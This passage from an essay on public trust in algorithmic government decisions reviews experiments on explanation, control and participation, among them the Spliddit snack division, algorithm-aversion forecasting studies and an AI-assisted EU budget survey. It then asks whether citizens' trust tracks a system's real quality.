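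The policy area also made a large difference in the British juries on explanation, whereas the Germans valued features in much the same way in policing and health care. This may be because the jurors considered decisions about a particular patient or defendant, while the Germans chose a system for their whole municipality. Robertson and Salehi's objection to ranked school choices also applies here. Someone who expects the police to stop him more often whichever version is chosen can choose "no algorithm", but cannot ask for different policing.

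### Control over the result

Experiments on whether having a say changes people's judgement mostly use small decisions because these let researchers give participants real control. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. The groups used Spliddit, a website that divides goods using a mathematical definition of fairness, and each person entered how much they wanted each item.

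Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7 when they first saw it, again after an explanation, and again after a chance to discuss and change it. The explanation described the formula and showed everyone's preferences beside what they had received. The averages below combine the paper's figures for people who were satisfied at first and those who were not.

| When participants rated the result | Own share | Whole group's result |
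|---|---|---|
| On first seeing it | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| After the explanation | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Explanation alone had little overall effect because it raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Those who had been happy with their own share lowered their rating from 6.5 to 5.9, in some cases because they learned that others had done much better or worse. Control raised the ratings much more, even though only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything. Some participants tried other divisions and found that none was better.

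The study cannot show how much of this came from control itself, because every group went through the same stages in the same order, and the last stage included a discussion. Many participants valued the discussion because they learned why others wanted particular items. Not everyone felt free to use their control. In one group, a participant offered an item to someone who wanted it more, and both agreed to the exchange. A third person then pointed out that it would reduce the giver's score, and the group kept the original division.

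In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) randomly assigned participants different amounts of control. Participants predicted how students had ranked on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first study, with 288 people, only 32 per cent chose the model if they could not change its forecasts. If they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. The second study, with 816 people, tested smaller adjustments:

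| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Permission to change a forecast by 2 percentiles gives people almost no control, but it raised acceptance by 21 points. A third study, with 818 people, found that participants who had been able to adjust the model also rated its performance relative to their own more highly. The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people adjust another person's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 per cent.

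These participants used a forecasting tool, so they resemble caseworkers more than applicants. For people subject to automated decisions, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer and that explanations made the information seem fairer. It found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

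Letting people interact with an automated system may achieve little if they have no power over the decision. *From Explaining to Engaging* (2025) gave 562 people descriptions of an AI decision in public administration. Some received a fixed explanation, others could reorder the factors behind the decision, and others could ask questions. Neither kind of interaction significantly changed how fair people thought the system was or how willing they were to adopt it. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

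### Political decisions and people outside the room

Snacks and test scores are very different from public policy. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, randomly gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three accounts of how the EU sets its budget. In the first, politicians decided alone. In the second, politicians debated an AI system's proposal and could change it. In the third, the AI system decided, and officials only checked and signed the result. Respondents rated the process from 1 to 5.

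| Average rating | Politicians alone | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| The process is fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Respondent accepts the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

Respondents thought citizens had little influence even over politicians, and less once AI was involved. Yet they accepted the decision almost as readily when politicians debated the AI's proposal as when politicians handled the whole process. Acceptance fell by about half a point only when politicians did nothing but sign. Starke and Lünich had expected people to think that AI would achieve the budget's goals better, but respondents rated it worse. The experiment changed who decided, not whether citizens took part, so it measures the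 harm from delegation more than the benefit of having a say. The panel was also unrepresentative, as 59 per cent had a tertiary education.

Research on citizens' panels gives a city little reason to expect that consulting twenty former applicants will reassure the thousands who were not there. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* reports survey experiments about panels in three US states, in which respondents were on average uncertain about the panels or inclined to distrust them. Learning details of how the panels worked did not make respondents see them as more legitimate, and one result suggested that learning about balanced testimony from both parties reduced trust. Trust was higher among people of colour, poorer people and young people, so a panel may reassure some of the groups that officials find hardest to reach.

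### Why trust is not a match with public values

In the forecasting experiments, the model was equally accurate whether or not people could adjust it, so the higher opinion of those who could adjust it is not evidence that it was better. Suppose the welfare office lets caseworkers move each applicant's score up or down by 2 points out of 100. More caseworkers might accept the software, but it would still send almost the same 500 people to investigators, about as many of them needlessly. The system would do no better on the request, outcome or population test.

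Greater acceptance was useful in the forecasting experiments because the model was better than most people. In the second round of the third study, people who used their own forecasts missed by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments to the model. Dietvorst and colleagues could recommend giving people a little control because they had measured accuracy separately. An office that has not measured accuracy might use the same technique to win support for a system that makes worse decisions than its staff.

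Giving people a say can also shift blame onto them. Twelve of the participants who divided snacks concluded that any unfairness came from what people had entered, not from the algorithm. One told Lee and colleagues, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Blaming participants may be reasonable when four people are sharing chocolate and each has stated their wishes. It would be much less reasonable for a city to tell former applicants that they were partly responsible for the needless investigations because they had helped to choose the data.

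Trust can fall for good reasons too. The satisfied participants who lowered their ratings after seeing everyone's results had learned something true about the division. At the welfare office, a former applicant who learns that 300 of 500 investigations were needless should probably trust the selection less. If the city measured the success of its consultation by trust, it would record her better understanding as a failure. But people may also see a process as unfair even if it is fair by some objective standard.

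A better experiment would vary both the quality of the system and whether people have a say in it. Researchers could randomly assign people to a system that makes few mistakes or one that makes many, and let half of each group examine and influence it. If participation helps people judge the system, those who participate should trust the good system more, and the bad one less, than those who don't. An equal rise in trust for both systems would mean that participation made people more trusting without helping them judge.

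### What follows from weak demand

An official could use the German results to argue that effectiveness should come first. Residents pay for the software and live with the burglaries, and on average they would accept less involvement in exchange for better predictions. Consultation also takes money and staff time that the city could spend on improving the system. Officials who insist on more participation than residents want are putting their own idea of good government ahead of the public's.

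König and colleagues accept that policymakers could cite public demand to justify a less transparent algorithm. But they argue that if citizens are unlikely to press for accountability, firm rules become more important, because citizens will not restrain officials who care mainly about performance. They also note that people might answer differently if an algorithm had harmed them or if they had more at stake.

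The disagreement depends partly on whose interests a say protects. If it serves the public as a whole, like longer library opening hours, the public can reasonably decide that it costs too much. But if it protects the person whom the system wrongly selects, other people's willingness to do without it counts for much less. Most residents will never need to appeal against a benefits decision, so a survey of them would understate the value of appeals.

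The German experiment also presented the detection rate to respondents as a fact. In practice, somebody has to measure it, and if only the software company understands the system, residents have only the company's word that it predicts 15 burglaries in 100. They cannot sensibly trade independent testing for greater effectiveness, because they need the testing to confirm that the system is effective.

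Weak demand for a say is more relevant to how much consultation a city holds, and what kind. Respondents valued giving an opinion and giving consent equally, so their choices give a city no reason to prefer a binding panel to an advisory one. It would have to justify a panel's binding power on other grounds, such as the harm a mistake could do. A city might reasonably decide against a month of workshops on parking cameras, but it would still need to let drivers contest their fines and let outsiders check how often the cameras misread number plates.
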